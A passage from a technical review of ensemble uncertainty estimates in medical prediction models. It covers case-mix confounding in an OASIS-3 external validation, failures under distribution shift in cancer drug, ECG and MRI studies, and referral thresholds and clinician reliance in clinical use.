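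Hariharan and colleagues call the aleatoric estimate stable because all three ratios are within 15 per cent of 1. They do not justify that limit, and whether the ratios meet it depends on whether they compare standard deviations or variances. If they compare standard deviations, as the study's other tables do, the hippocampal ratio of 1.09 corresponds to a variance ratio of 1.19, which is outside the limit. A stricter test would set the limit in advance and require each ratio's whole confidence interval to lie within it.

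A stable aleatoric estimate can still be wrong, since a network that predicted the same variance for everyone would have a ratio of exactly 1. The team would need to compare the predicted spread with the actual spread of outcomes in OASIS-3. The actual spread might differ from ADNI's because OASIS-3 has a slower average decline and a wider range of dementias.

### Case mix as a rival explanation

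Epistemic estimates differ so much between diagnoses that a change in case mix alone could raise the average. Of the ADNI test records, 38 per cent came from normal patients, 48 per cent from patients with MCI and 14 per cent from patients with dementia. The epistemic standard deviation for the dementia score averaged 0.468 across these records.

Now imagine a new cohort with 25, 45 and 30 per cent, in which each diagnosis keeps its ADNI average from the previous section. The mean becomes

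0.25 × 0.123 + 0.45 × 0.600 + 0.30 × 0.959 = 0.588

This is 1.26 times the ADNI figure, although the ensemble's members differ no more in their predictions for these patients than for ADNI patients with the same diagnosis. Most of the reported rise of 1.34 could arise this way.

The aleatoric estimate also increases with severity, and the same change in case mix would raise it by a factor of 1.12, more than the 1.06 observed. A change half as large would match the 1.06 but would raise the epistemic estimate by a factor of only 1.13, leaving a factor of about 1.19 unexplained. So a shift towards sicker patients probably accounts for only part of the rise in the epistemic estimate. This assumes that the ADNI averages are reliable, which is doubtful because the figures by diagnosis do not agree with the study's overall figures.

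The real OASIS-3 cohort does not resemble the invented one. OASIS reports each participant's highest overall dementia rating, where 0 is normal, 0.5 is very mild impairment and 1 or more is dementia. Hüppi and colleagues instead report initial diagnoses. The table applies the ADNI averages to both sets of data.

| Case mix | Normal / impaired / dementia | Expected epistemic ratio | Expected aleatoric ratio |
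|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 25 / 45 / 30% | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| OASIS-3, worst rating ever | 55 / 22 / 24% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| OASIS-3, diagnosis at the start | 81 / 2 / 18% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Reported by Hariharan and colleagues | not given | 1.34 | 1.06 |

With either real case mix, the average epistemic estimate should have fallen. Even if everyone who ever had a rating above 0 counted as having dementia, the expected ratio would be only 1.07. If the 300 patients were typical of OASIS-3, case mix therefore made the average rise less than it otherwise would have, and the epistemic estimate within each diagnosis rose by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.2.

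That would strengthen the main result but weaken the claim about the aleatoric estimate. With the healthier case mixes, the aleatoric estimate within each diagnosis must have risen by 8 to 24 per cent to produce the reported 1.06. A rise of 24 per cent is well outside the 15 per cent band, so the estimate might appear stable because a healthier cohort offset noisier forecasts.

Hariharan and colleagues do not give the number of patients with each diagnosis, so the case mix of the 300 is uncertain. If each diagnosis had the same distribution of dementia scores in both cohorts, the invented change in case mix could produce a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of at most 0.16, far below the 0.384 they report. A healthier cohort could easily produce the larger value. Hüppi and colleagues found that 55 per cent of their OASIS-3 participants had a score of 0 at the start and no later change, compared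 with 21 per cent in ADNI, a gap of about 0.35. These figures suggest, but do not prove, that the 300 patients were healthier than the preprint describes.

### Uncertainty and error within OASIS-3

Hariharan and colleagues also checked whether the epistemic standard deviation was higher for patients whose predicted diagnosis was wrong. Among the 300 patients, its correlation with whether the prediction was wrong was 0.341, and its rank correlation with the number of stages by which the prediction was wrong was 0.318.

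The two correlations test almost the same thing. The study reports no errors of more than one stage on OASIS-3, so the number of stages is always 0 or 1 and shows only whether a prediction was right or wrong. The second correlation therefore does not support the preprint's claim that the more uncertain records had larger errors.

If the 300 records are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the first correlation is about 0.24 to 0.44, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. If a quarter of the predictions were wrong, the rank correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71 for detecting errors. The most uncertain 30 per cent of records contained about 61 per cent of the errors. At the same 25 per cent error rate, about half of the predictions for those records would be wrong, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. This could help clinicians decide which cases to refer,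 but the patient's diagnosis might identify the same high-error group without an ensemble.

Suppose that 5 per cent of predictions are wrong for normal patients and 35 per cent for each of the other two groups. These rates are invented, but they give a balanced accuracy of 0.75, very close to the reported figure. Suppose also that the case mix is based on each person's worst rating, and that every patient is assigned the average epistemic estimate for their diagnosis. The correlation between estimate and error is then 0.36, and the 30 per cent of patients with the highest estimates account for 57 per cent of the errors. This nearly reproduces the published results, although the estimate cannot distinguish correct from incorrect predictions within a diagnosis. The average aleatoric estimates give almost the same correlation, 0.34.

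Errors may have been equally common in all three diagnoses, in which case differences between the groups could not explain the correlation. But Hüppi and colleagues found larger errors in more impaired patients when they moved their models between cohorts, so the explanation is plausible enough to need testing. Calculating the correlation within each diagnosis would test it, and comparing the ensemble's disagreement with the aleatoric estimate would show whether the disagreement adds anything.

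The uncertainty and the errors also come from different tasks. The epistemic estimate is for five-year forecasts of scores and brain volume, while the errors are in the diagnosis at the next visit. Hariharan and colleagues do not specify which of the three forecasts supplied the estimate. They also do not report the corresponding correlation for ADNI, so we cannot tell whether the link between uncertainty and error became stronger or weaker in the new cohort.

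### What a stronger repeat would need

The study is good evidence that the model was less accurate on these 300 patients, and moderate evidence that its epistemic estimate was higher for them and was associated with wrong diagnoses. It cannot show that the new cohort's unfamiliarity caused either the higher estimate or the association, because filled-in scores, measurement differences and diagnosis are all possible causes.

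The team could improve the test without any new training. It could publish the diagnosis counts for the 300 patients, calculate both ratios and the correlation with error within each diagnosis, and resample whole patients to obtain intervals. The subtraction formula counts noise from earlier visits as epistemic, so the team could replace it with the variance between the members' average trajectories. Running the ADNI test patients with the same six averages filled in would measure the effect of the missing tests. The team could also include more than 300 patients, since 662 OASIS-3 participants met Hüppi and colleagues' requirement of at least three clinical assessments.

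With more computing time, the team could train several ensembles without the six missing inputs and test them on more than one external cohort. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that a model can do well on one or two external cohorts because their patients happen to resemble the training patients.

Training on OASIS-3 and testing on ADNI would help show whether the epistemic estimate responds to unfamiliar patients or only to sicker ones. If the estimate rises only because the test cohort is sicker, it should fall when the cohorts are swapped. In the invented example, the ratio would go from 1.26 to about 0.79. An estimate that responds to unfamiliar patients should rise in both directions. Hüppi and colleagues trained their models in both directions and found that accuracy fell each time, so the two cohorts are suitable for this test.

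## Why the estimate rises on some new cohorts and not on others

The OASIS-3 comparison covers one pair of cohorts. Researchers have also tested uncertainty estimates on other unfamiliar medical data, including cancer cells, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and scans. In some tests the estimates rose sharply, while in others they barely changed even though the model made many more errors.

### Cancer cells from other laboratories

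*Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (Iversen, Renard and Baum, 2026) compared seven methods of predicting how strongly a drug acts on cancer cells from the cells' gene activity and the drug's chemical structure. One method was a kind of bootstrap ensemble, made up of ten networks that each trained on resampled data and predicted a normal distribution.

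The researchers trained the models on CTRPv2, a collection of drug tests, and applied them to three other datasets to see how the estimates respond to real shifts. They then used the AUROC to measure how well the models' uncertainty distinguished new cases from familiar ones.

| New data | What differed from training | Response of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GDSC cell lines, same technique for measuring gene activity | Cells and drug tests | Weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6 |
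| BeatAML, leukaemia samples taken from patients | Laboratory, and patient samples instead of cultured cells | Every method responded |
| GDSC cell lines, different technique for gene activity | Cells, drug tests and measurement technique | Strongest, but a single network missed it |

The first and last rows use the same collection of drug tests and differ mainly in how a laboratory measured gene activity. The uncertainty estimate therefore rose most when the instrument changed rather than the biology. The rise was still a useful warning, because prediction errors also increased.

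The BeatAML result has an alternative explanation. In models trained on GDSC, the ensemble's total uncertainty was highest for leukaemia and lymphoma cells, even though the training data contained many of them. BeatAML consists entirely of leukaemia samples, so its case mix alone could have raised the uncertainty.

The methods that responded best to shift were not the best at finding errors among familiar cases. Iversen and colleagues scored how well each method ranked errors, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). The ensemble scored 0.52, and a single network that estimated only aleatoric uncertainty scored nearly the same, 0.51. A random forest, which measures disagreement among decision trees, scored 0.42, and Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.21. Keeping only the 10 per cent of predictions with the lowest uncertainty cut the ensemble's average squared error by 64 per cent. Disagreement between networks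 added almost nothing to that selection, but the single network was the only method whose uncertainty estimate did not rise with the new measurement technique.

### Electrocardiograms from three countries

Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, trained networks to recognise nine findings in ECGs from a Chinese collection and tested them on 4,301 recordings from Georgia in the United States and on recordings from PTB-XL, a German collection. For a seed ensemble of fifteen networks, they set a threshold on between-member variance that would reject 15 per cent of the training recordings, and applied it everywhere. The error rates below follow from their published rejection figures.

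| Test recordings | Rejected | Wrong before rejection | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (held out from training) | 21% | 20% | 11% |
| United States | 39% | 35% | 19% |
| Germany | 32% | 39% | 25% |

The epistemic estimate rose in both external cohorts, as it should, but not by enough. Among the recordings that the ensemble accepted, the error rate was more than twice as high in Germany as in China. The ensemble also rejected fewer recordings from Germany than from the United States, although it made more errors on the German ones, so using the rejection rate to judge where the model worked worst would have identified the wrong country.

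The team also tested recordings from patients with heart attacks or enlarged hearts, neither of which was among the nine findings the ensemble was trained to identify. The ensemble rejected 63 and 67 per cent of these recordings, respectively, and accepted the rest, about a third.

Vranken, van de Leur and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, compared six methods on 526,656 ECGs from three datasets and found the largest benefit from modelling both kinds of uncertainty. High uncertainty was also associated with disagreement among cardiologists about the same recording. This suggests that many recordings were uncertain because they were ambiguous, not because they came from an unfamiliar hospital.

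### Scans that the ensemble misread with confidence

The clearest negative results come from segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ or tumour on a scan. In *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) trained a seed ensemble of twenty networks to outline the hippocampus on MRI scans. When they blurred or rotated the test scans, accuracy fell but the ensemble's uncertainty stayed low. They also trained networks on abdominal CT scans and tested them on MRI scans. Accuracy fell again, and none of their methods gave high uncertainty.

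The measured entropy was the total, not split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The epistemic part cannot exceed the total, so the ensemble's low values show that its epistemic estimate was also low.

Javanbakhat and colleagues had better results with a method that repeatedly restarts the training of one network and saves a copy at the end of each cycle. The copies disagreed more, and the method gave the highest uncertainty on rotated scans and on kidney scans with missing blocks. But it was less accurate on ordinary scans. For the abdomen, its Dice score (overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the ensemble. The published histograms show uncertainty only for the altered scans, so some of the difference between the methods may also exist on unaltered scans.

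A study of throat cancer was more encouraging. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues, in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, trained an ensemble of five networks on 224 patients and tested it on 67 from another hospital. The lower the ensemble's uncertainty, the better its outlines matched the clinician's (correlation 0.69). Referring 22 per cent of the patients raised the average Dice score by 5 per cent. Total uncertainty, not its epistemic part, again had the highest correlation. The test was easier than clinical use because the team cropped every scan around the tumour's known position, so the networks could not outline tissue elsewhere in the scan by mistake.

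Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to estimate a child's age from images of the hand, then tested them on microscope images of breast tissue. Such images provide no basis for estimating age, but the calibrated uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout rose only slightly. The uncertainty from an ensemble of five networks rose more. On ordinary hand images, however, the ensemble was worse at identifying which predictions to reject, and discarding its most uncertain predictions at first increased its average error.

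### Members that extrapolate alike

Ensemble members are trained on the same patients with the same procedure, and either can make their predictions agree even where the training data provides no information. Suppose each member is a linear model with an input for a new drug that no training patient took, coded 1 for patients who take it and 0 otherwise. The input is always 0 in training, so its weight never affects the loss, and each member keeps the random weight it started with.

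If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first patient on the drug adds a variance of 0.01 to the members' forecasts. This variance is the same whether the drug has no effect or slows decline by 3 points a year. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, reduces it. If every unused weight shrinks to a tenth of its starting value, the added variance falls to 0.0001. Bootstrapping the training data does not help, because the drug input is 0 in every resample.

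Networks with several layers behave less predictably, but they can also agree far from the data. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) trained 27 networks of different sizes to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. The networks disagreed little in part of the gap between the crescents, where there were no training points. On a second artificial problem, made of vertical stripes, disagreement was much higher below the data than above it, although nothing in the problem distinguished the two directions. These accidental effects of extrapolation add to the bias that an ensemble's members share, which no ensemble can measure.

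### Familiar features from unfamiliar patients

A network condenses its inputs into internal features before forecasting, and an unusual patient can end up with ordinary features. Suppose the two correlated measures in the previous section's example are memory impairment and brain shrinkage. They are nearly interchangeable in training, so weight decay pushes the network toward using their sum.

A patient with a memory score of 2 and a shrinkage score of −2 has severe memory loss but an unusually well-preserved brain. By the formula given there, this patient's squared distance is

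(2² − 1.6 × 2 × (−2) + (−2)²) / 0.36 = 40

compared with an average of 2 in the training data. Yet the sum of the two measures is 0, the same as for a completely average patient. If every member relies on that sum, they all make the average forecast and agree about it.

Networks that process a long medical record can lose information in a similar way. The intensive-care networks in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* average the internal features of all the entries in a patient's record before making a prediction, so a patient whose features swing between −2 and +2 has the same average as one whose features stay at 0. The paper suggests this averaging as one reason even a method designed to detect distance missed many altered patient records.

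### What preprocessing hides

Rescaling can remove a difference between cohorts before the data reach the network. Suppose the average dementia score is 2 in the training cohort and 6 in a new clinic, and the clinic's software rescales each cohort to a mean of 0. A typical patient at the new clinic, with a score of 6, then gets the same rescaled value as a training patient with a score of 2. The forecast will be too optimistic, and no uncertainty estimate calculated from the rescaled data can show it. The scaling constants therefore have to come from the training cohort, as they did for Iversen and colleagues' gene measurements.

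Cutting off extreme values has a similar effect. Sahlsten and colleagues limited CT density values to between −200 and 200, so dense bone and metal implants, which both lie above 200, received the same value. Barandas and colleagues kept only the middle ten seconds of longer ECGs, which removes any irregular heartbeat outside that window. Both steps are sensible ways to prepare data, but they limit what the network's uncertainty estimate can detect.

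### Two hospitals with the same inputs

The hardest case is a concept shift, in which patients' measurements look the same but relate differently to their outcomes. Suppose a network is trained on patients from hospital A. Patients at hospital B have the same distribution of recorded measurements but decline faster because of an unrecorded difference in care. For patients with one set of measurements, the figures might be as follows.

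| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast change in dementia score per year | 1 | 1 |
| True average change | 1 | 3 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected squared error | 1 | 5 |

The error is five times as large at hospital B, but both estimates are unchanged. A better method would not help, because any uncertainty estimate of this kind depends only on the patient's inputs and the trained model. Patients with the same inputs therefore get the same estimate at either hospital. The distribution of estimates is also the same at both hospitals, so the averages can differ only by chance.

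Adding the hospital's name as an input is of limited help because every training patient has the same value for it, as with the new drug. If a method raised its uncertainty estimate whenever this value changed, the estimate would rise at hospital B, but it would rise just as much at a hospital where nothing important had changed.

Barandas and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their ECG labels. The Chinese collection used one label for a normal ECG. The standardised labels for the German collection, PTB-XL, combined "normal ECG" with "sinus rhythm", which only means that the heart's natural pacemaker sets the beat. A recording can show sinus rhythm and still be abnormal, so the same trace could have different correct labels in the two collections. The seed ensemble's F1 score, which combines missed and false findings and is 1 at best, was 0.559 on the whole German collection.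 It rose to 0.699 when the team kept only the normal recordings that matched the Chinese definition. Choosing different recordings may account for some of the gain, but the networks and their estimates for the remaining recordings were unchanged.

### Rises on harmless differences

An epistemic estimate can also rise when forecasts are about as good as before. Suppose a new scanner produces brighter images, and brightness is unrelated to the outcome. Each of five networks has learned a small accidental weight for brightness, and the weights vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If brightness increases by 3 units, the between-member variance rises by 3² × 0.1² = 0.09. The epistemic estimate in the five-network example from the section on ensembles would then rise from 0.025 to 0.115, more than four times as high.

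The accidental weights mostly cancel in the average forecast, so its expected squared error rises by only 0.09/5 = 0.018. With a noise variance of about 1.1, that is an increase of less than 2 per cent. A clinic that saw only the uncertainty estimate would think the model had become much less reliable.

Laves and colleagues used a change in image contrast as their moderate shift, and the calibrated dropout estimate could detect it. They did not report how accurately the networks estimated age from the altered images, so it is unclear whether the higher uncertainty reflected larger errors. It is also unclear whether the rise for hippocampal volume in OASIS-3 reflected larger errors.

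A difference between cohorts can be medically irrelevant and still affect the model. In the drug study, the change of measurement technique gave researchers no new information about the cells, but it made the predictions worse. The right response to such a shift is to convert the measurements to a common form, since collecting data from more patients with the old instrument would be useless.

### Why the aleatoric estimate moves too

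An aleatoric estimate can change even if the noise and case mix stay the same, because the network extrapolates its predicted variance to unfamiliar patients just as it extrapolates the mean.

For yes-or-no outcomes the link is even closer, because the same predicted probability determines both the forecast and the aleatoric estimate. Suppose all five members predict a risk of 0.95 for a patient on a clear scan, and 0.70 on a scan from an unfamiliar machine. The entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.61. Since their predictions are identical on each scan, the whole increase counts as aleatoric, even if the new scan contains just as much information and the networks process it less accurately.

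The ECG results show how strong this effect can be. In recognising heart-attack recordings as unfamiliar, the seed ensemble's aleatoric estimate had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly higher than the 0.751 for its epistemic estimate. For enlarged hearts, the epistemic estimate did better, at 0.787 against 0.740, but both estimates were useful for both conditions.

The drug study found a clearer separation on artificially altered inputs, where the aleatoric estimates moved much less than ensemble disagreement did. But when the measurement technique really changed, the aleatoric estimate changed for the network that predicted the 5th and 95th percentiles and not for the one that predicted a bell curve, though both methods were purely aleatoric. A stable aleatoric estimate may therefore reflect the choice of method more than stability in the disease.

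### What other methods can detect

Ensembles are not the only way to look for unfamiliar patients, and the alternatives have different blind spots.

| What is new | Distance measure or widening prior | Test on a batch's inputs | Comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient with unusual measurements | Often detects it | No | No |
| A small shift in every patient | Rarely detects it | Yes, with enough patients | Only if errors change |
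| A difference that preprocessing removes | No | Only in the raw data | Only if errors change |
| A changed outcome rule | No | No | Yes, with enough outcomes |
| A harmless change of scanner | May give a false alarm | May give a false alarm | No alarm |

### Measuring distance inside the network

A distance-aware network is designed to give higher uncertainty for patients who are further from the training data. One example, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze the distances between patients, so that patients with different inputs also have different internal features. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, so its variance depends on how far a patient's features are from those of the training patients. Blattmann and colleagues got better estimates from a Gaussian process layer than from an ensemble.

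*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* compared this method with an ensemble on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The models used the first 48 hours of each stay to predict death in hospital, and both had an AUROC of about 0.85. The researchers then simulated unfamiliar patients by replacing some or all of a patient's record entries with random numbers or entries from other patients. They classed a patient as unfamiliar if the uncertainty was above a threshold that 30 per cent of ordinary test patients exceeded.

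| Replacement entries | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.6% | under 0.7% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

The second row is closer to clinical use, because each entry is realistic and only the combination is strange. SNGP was better, but it still missed more than a fifth of these patients at a threshold that gave many false alarms. These patients are hard to detect partly because intensive-care records are repetitive, so swapping one patient's heart rate for another's may change little. The networks also used attention, which weighs the entries in a record against each other, and the standard version does not preserve distances. These artificial patients may not resemble those of another hospital, and some may combine measurements that no real person could have.

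Distance measures added to an ordinary network did poorly on ECGs. The Mahalanobis distance, which Mucsányi and colleagues found best at detecting corrupted photographs, had an AUROC of only 0.61 for heart attacks and 0.57 for enlarged hearts. Barandas and colleagues suggest that recordings of a new heart disease can be statistically similar to recordings of known ones, whereas most tests of these methods use entirely different kinds of data.

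Distance also has a more basic limitation, because patients far from the training data can still be easy to classify. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one measurement. If the training patients all lie near the point where the likely answer changes from no to yes, the model learns where that point is and can classify extreme patients correctly, however far away they are. If the training patients are all at the extremes, the model never learns where the change occurs and makes many errors in the middle. A fixed distance measure treats the new patients as unfamiliar in both cases.

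### A prior that widens

Slavutsky and Blei propose a Bayesian method in which the prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, depends partly on the new patient's measurements. An ordinary Bayesian network updates its prior using only the training data, so the updated distribution is the same for every new patient.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the prior scores each setting of the weights by summing log p + log(1 − p) over the training patients and the new patient, where p is the risk that those weights predict for each patient. The score is highest when every p is 50 per cent. If two settings differ only in their prediction for the new patient, the one that predicts 50 per cent has a prior density 5.3 times as high as the one that predicts 95 per cent (0.25 against 0.0475). For a patient like those in training, the observed outcomes easily outweigh this bias towards 50 per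 cent. They may provide little evidence about which weights are right for an unfamiliar patient, so the prior has more effect and the forecast stays uncertain.

Training the method requires shifted data, which a team usually lacks. Slavutsky and Blei therefore draw many small bootstrap samples from the training set, since a small sample often has an unusual mix of patients by chance. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates on both artificial and real data. But the samples differ only in their mix of existing patients, so they cannot include a drug that none of those patients took. The method also assumes that the rule linking measurements to outcomes stays the same, so it would not detect the difference at hospital B.

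### Testing a whole batch of patients

A shift in the estimates that is hard to detect in one patient can be easy to detect in the average over a hundred. If the estimates follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of about 0.6 in the drug study corresponds to a difference in means of 0.36 standard deviations. An alert set to flag 5 per cent of familiar patients would then flag only 10 per cent of the new ones. But the average estimate over 100 independent new patients has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so comparing it with the average of a large reference group would reveal the shift about 95 per cent of the time, at the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

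A team can apply the same test to the raw measurements or the network's internal features. Barandas and colleagues compared internal features in training and test recordings using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one set must move, on average, to match those in the other. Across the nine findings and three collections, a larger distance went with a larger loss of performance (correlation −0.92). But they calculated the distance separately for each finding, which requires the correct diagnoses. A new hospital could calculate only the overall distance before its doctors had labelled any recordings.

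Batch tests become too sensitive as the number of patients grows. With 10,000 patients, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations is three standard errors and will usually trigger an alarm, although it may have no effect on forecasts. The tests also cannot show which patients are affected, or whether the cause is a new scanner, a different case mix or a fault in the data.

No test on the inputs can distinguish hospital B from hospital A, but comparing the forecasts with a few patients' outcomes can. With forecasts 2 points too low on average and a noise standard deviation of 1, the average error for four patients would be about four standard errors from zero. However, this comparison has to wait for the outcomes, which takes five years for a five-year forecast.

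## Using the estimates in a clinical service

Because a memory clinic cannot wait five years to learn which of its five-year forecasts were wrong, it has to decide in advance which forecasts staff will check, how many they have time to check, and what evidence would make the clinic stop using the model.

### What each signal should trigger

Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty calls for review by a clinician. Lahoti and colleagues recommend deferring to a human expert when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and collecting more training data when epistemic uncertainty is high. Hariharan and colleagues suggest closer monitoring for patients with high aleatoric uncertainty, and human review or further tests for those with high epistemic uncertainty.

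Both proposals assume that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are separate, and many methods fail tests of that assumption. In either case, a reviewer can improve on the forecast only by using information or knowledge that the model lacks, such as what the patient's family has noticed at home. It therefore seems safer to choose patients for review by total uncertainty, which follows the expected error more closely. The split seems better used for decisions about what happens next, once it has passed those tests.

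| Signal | Action for the patient | Action for the service |
|---|---|---|
| High total uncertainty | A clinician reviews the forecast | None |
| High uncertainty, mostly aleatoric | Consider another test or an earlier visit | Consider adding a measurement to the model |
| High uncertainty, mostly epistemic | A specialist assesses the case without relying on the forecast | Recruit similar patients for training |
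| A measurement is missing or impossible | Give no forecast | Repair the data feed |
| Inputs or forecasts shift across many patients | Review more forecasts | Investigate the cause |
| Outcomes show too many errors | Review every forecast | Recalibrate or withdraw the model |

### Referral arithmetic for 1,000 patients

Among the OASIS-3 patients, the 30 per cent of records with the highest epistemic estimates contained about 61 per cent of the wrong diagnoses. Suppose a clinic applies the model to 1,000 patients, 250 of the predicted diagnoses are wrong, and the same percentages hold.

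| | Referral by epistemic estimate | Random referral |
|---|---|---|
| Patients reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Errors that reach a reviewer | 152 | 75 |
| Errors among the 700 unreviewed patients | 98 | 175 |
| Error rate among the unreviewed | 14% | 25% |

Referral by the epistemic estimate finds twice as many errors as random referral, but the exact number is uncertain. If a quarter of the 300 OASIS-3 predictions were wrong, the 61 per cent is based on only about 75 errors, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 72 per cent. In the clinic, referral would find between 125 and 180 errors.

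Random referral is also a weak baseline. The model already outputs a probability for each diagnosis, and if these probabilities are well calibrated, the chance that a prediction is wrong is 1 minus the highest of them. This chance is 50 per cent for a patient with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and 10 per cent for one with 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Ranking patients by this chance needs no ensemble. The probabilities may be badly calibrated on a new cohort, so ensemble disagreement could still add useful information, but Hariharan and colleagues do not compare the two rankings or test referral by total uncertainty.

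Even the patient's current diagnosis might identify errors almost as well as the ensemble. At the rate in the invented example in the OASIS-3 section, it would identify 142 of the 250 errors, ten fewer than the ensemble.

### When reviewers correct only some errors

Referral helps only if the reviewer notices the error. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues found that dermatologists who initially had the right answer kept it 85.6 per cent of the time when the AI gave wrong advice. The figure was 64.6 per cent for the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), who received advice from a chatbot-style model. Both figures exclude cases where the clinician was initially wrong, so clinicians probably correct a smaller share of all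 AI errors.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) includes cases in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Physicians who saw that diagnosis gave the right one 27 per cent of the time. Physicians who saw no AI diagnosis did no better on the same kind of case, at 24 per cent, so these cases were hard for people too.

| Share of referred errors corrected | Errors corrected | Errors left among 1,000 patients |
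|---|---|---|
| 100% | 152 | 98 |
| 86% | 130 | 120 |
| 65% | 98 | 152 |
| 27% | 41 | 209 |

Reviewers can also replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. In the radiology study, physicians gave the right diagnosis in only 64 per cent of cases where the AI was right. If reviewers at the clinic did the same, they would introduce 53 errors among the 148 referred patients with correct predictions and correct 41 among the other referred patients. The clinic would end up with 262 errors, more than without any review. This result is only a warning, because the study's confidence intervals are wide and its task was quite different. But it shows that a clinic needs to measure both how often reviewers correct wrong predictions and how often they replace correct ones with wrong ones.

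Forecasts are also harder to review than X-rays, because a radiologist looks for something that is already present, while a forecast concerns a diagnosis that hasn't been made yet. If the error comes from the unpredictability of the disease, a reviewer can at best make a plan that suits more than one outcome.

### How clinicians respond to displayed uncertainty

Instead of referring patients, a service could display the uncertainty beside every forecast and let clinicians decide how to use it. There is little evidence on how well this works. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each and found only two that tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, diagnostic performance improved overall but fell when the AI showed high certainty,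 possibly because clinicians trusted it too much. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

Smaller studies give reasons for caution. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a study in which five experts classified blood cells with uncertainty scores on display. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. In half of those responses, the model had given its error low uncertainty, so the scores were misleading. The reported result also has no comparison with experts who saw no scores, so it is hard to attribute the excess trust to the display.

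Clinicians may also barely react to the uncertainty they are shown. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain, a gap of 0.13. The gap was 0.07 when they could not see the AI's certainty, so showing it, together with explanations, added only 0.06.

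In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans with and without uncertainty information. The information raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut their review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Faster, more trusting review is an improvement only where the outlines are correct, and neither trust nor review time measures whether the physicians caught more of the incorrect ones.

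A service can avoid some of these problems by using uncertainty to decide who reads a case. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*. They used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 Dutch women, according to *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. When the AI was confident, it decided whether to recall the woman. Two radiologists read the other mammograms.

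*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9 per cent of examinations. Healthcare in Europe, another medical news site, reports 6.6 cancers detected and 23.7 recalls per 1,000 examinations, similar to the rates for two radiologists. The study measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average predicted score, which is total uncertainty, so it supports referral based on confidence but not the use of an epistemic estimate. It was also a simulation on old examinations. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, one of the researchers said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading.

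### Setting the threshold and the workload

A referral is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If p is the probability that a forecast is wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers correct, L the harm from an uncorrected error and R the cost of a review, a clinic should refer the patient when

p × c × L > R

Suppose leaving an error uncorrected is ten times as bad as doing one review. If reviewers correct every error, the clinic should refer any patient whose forecast has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Forecasts for the 700 patients with the lowest estimates are wrong 14 per cent of the time, so the clinic should refer those patients too. If reviewers correct only 65 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to about 15 per cent, and the clinic should refer only the 300 patients with the highest estimates. The threshold would rise further if reviewers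 also introduced errors.

Staff time may limit the number of reviews further. At 20 minutes each, 300 reviews take 100 hours. A clinic with only 60 hours can review 180 patients, and would naturally choose those with the highest estimates. Ranking patients within the top 300 may not help much, however, because the AUROC of about 0.71 estimated earlier for OASIS-3 is almost exactly what a simple high-or-low flag would achieve with these error rates. If the order within the top 300 is uninformative, 180 reviews would cover about 91 errors and leave 159 among the 820 unreviewed patients, an error rate of 19 per cent.

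### The same threshold at another hospital

A threshold is fixed, but the estimates it applies to can be higher or lower at another hospital. Suppose a team sets the threshold to refer 30 per cent of its training cohort, and the logarithms of the epistemic standard deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, roughly the spread between patients in ADNI.

| New hospital's estimates compared with training | Referrals per 1,000 patients |
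|---|---|
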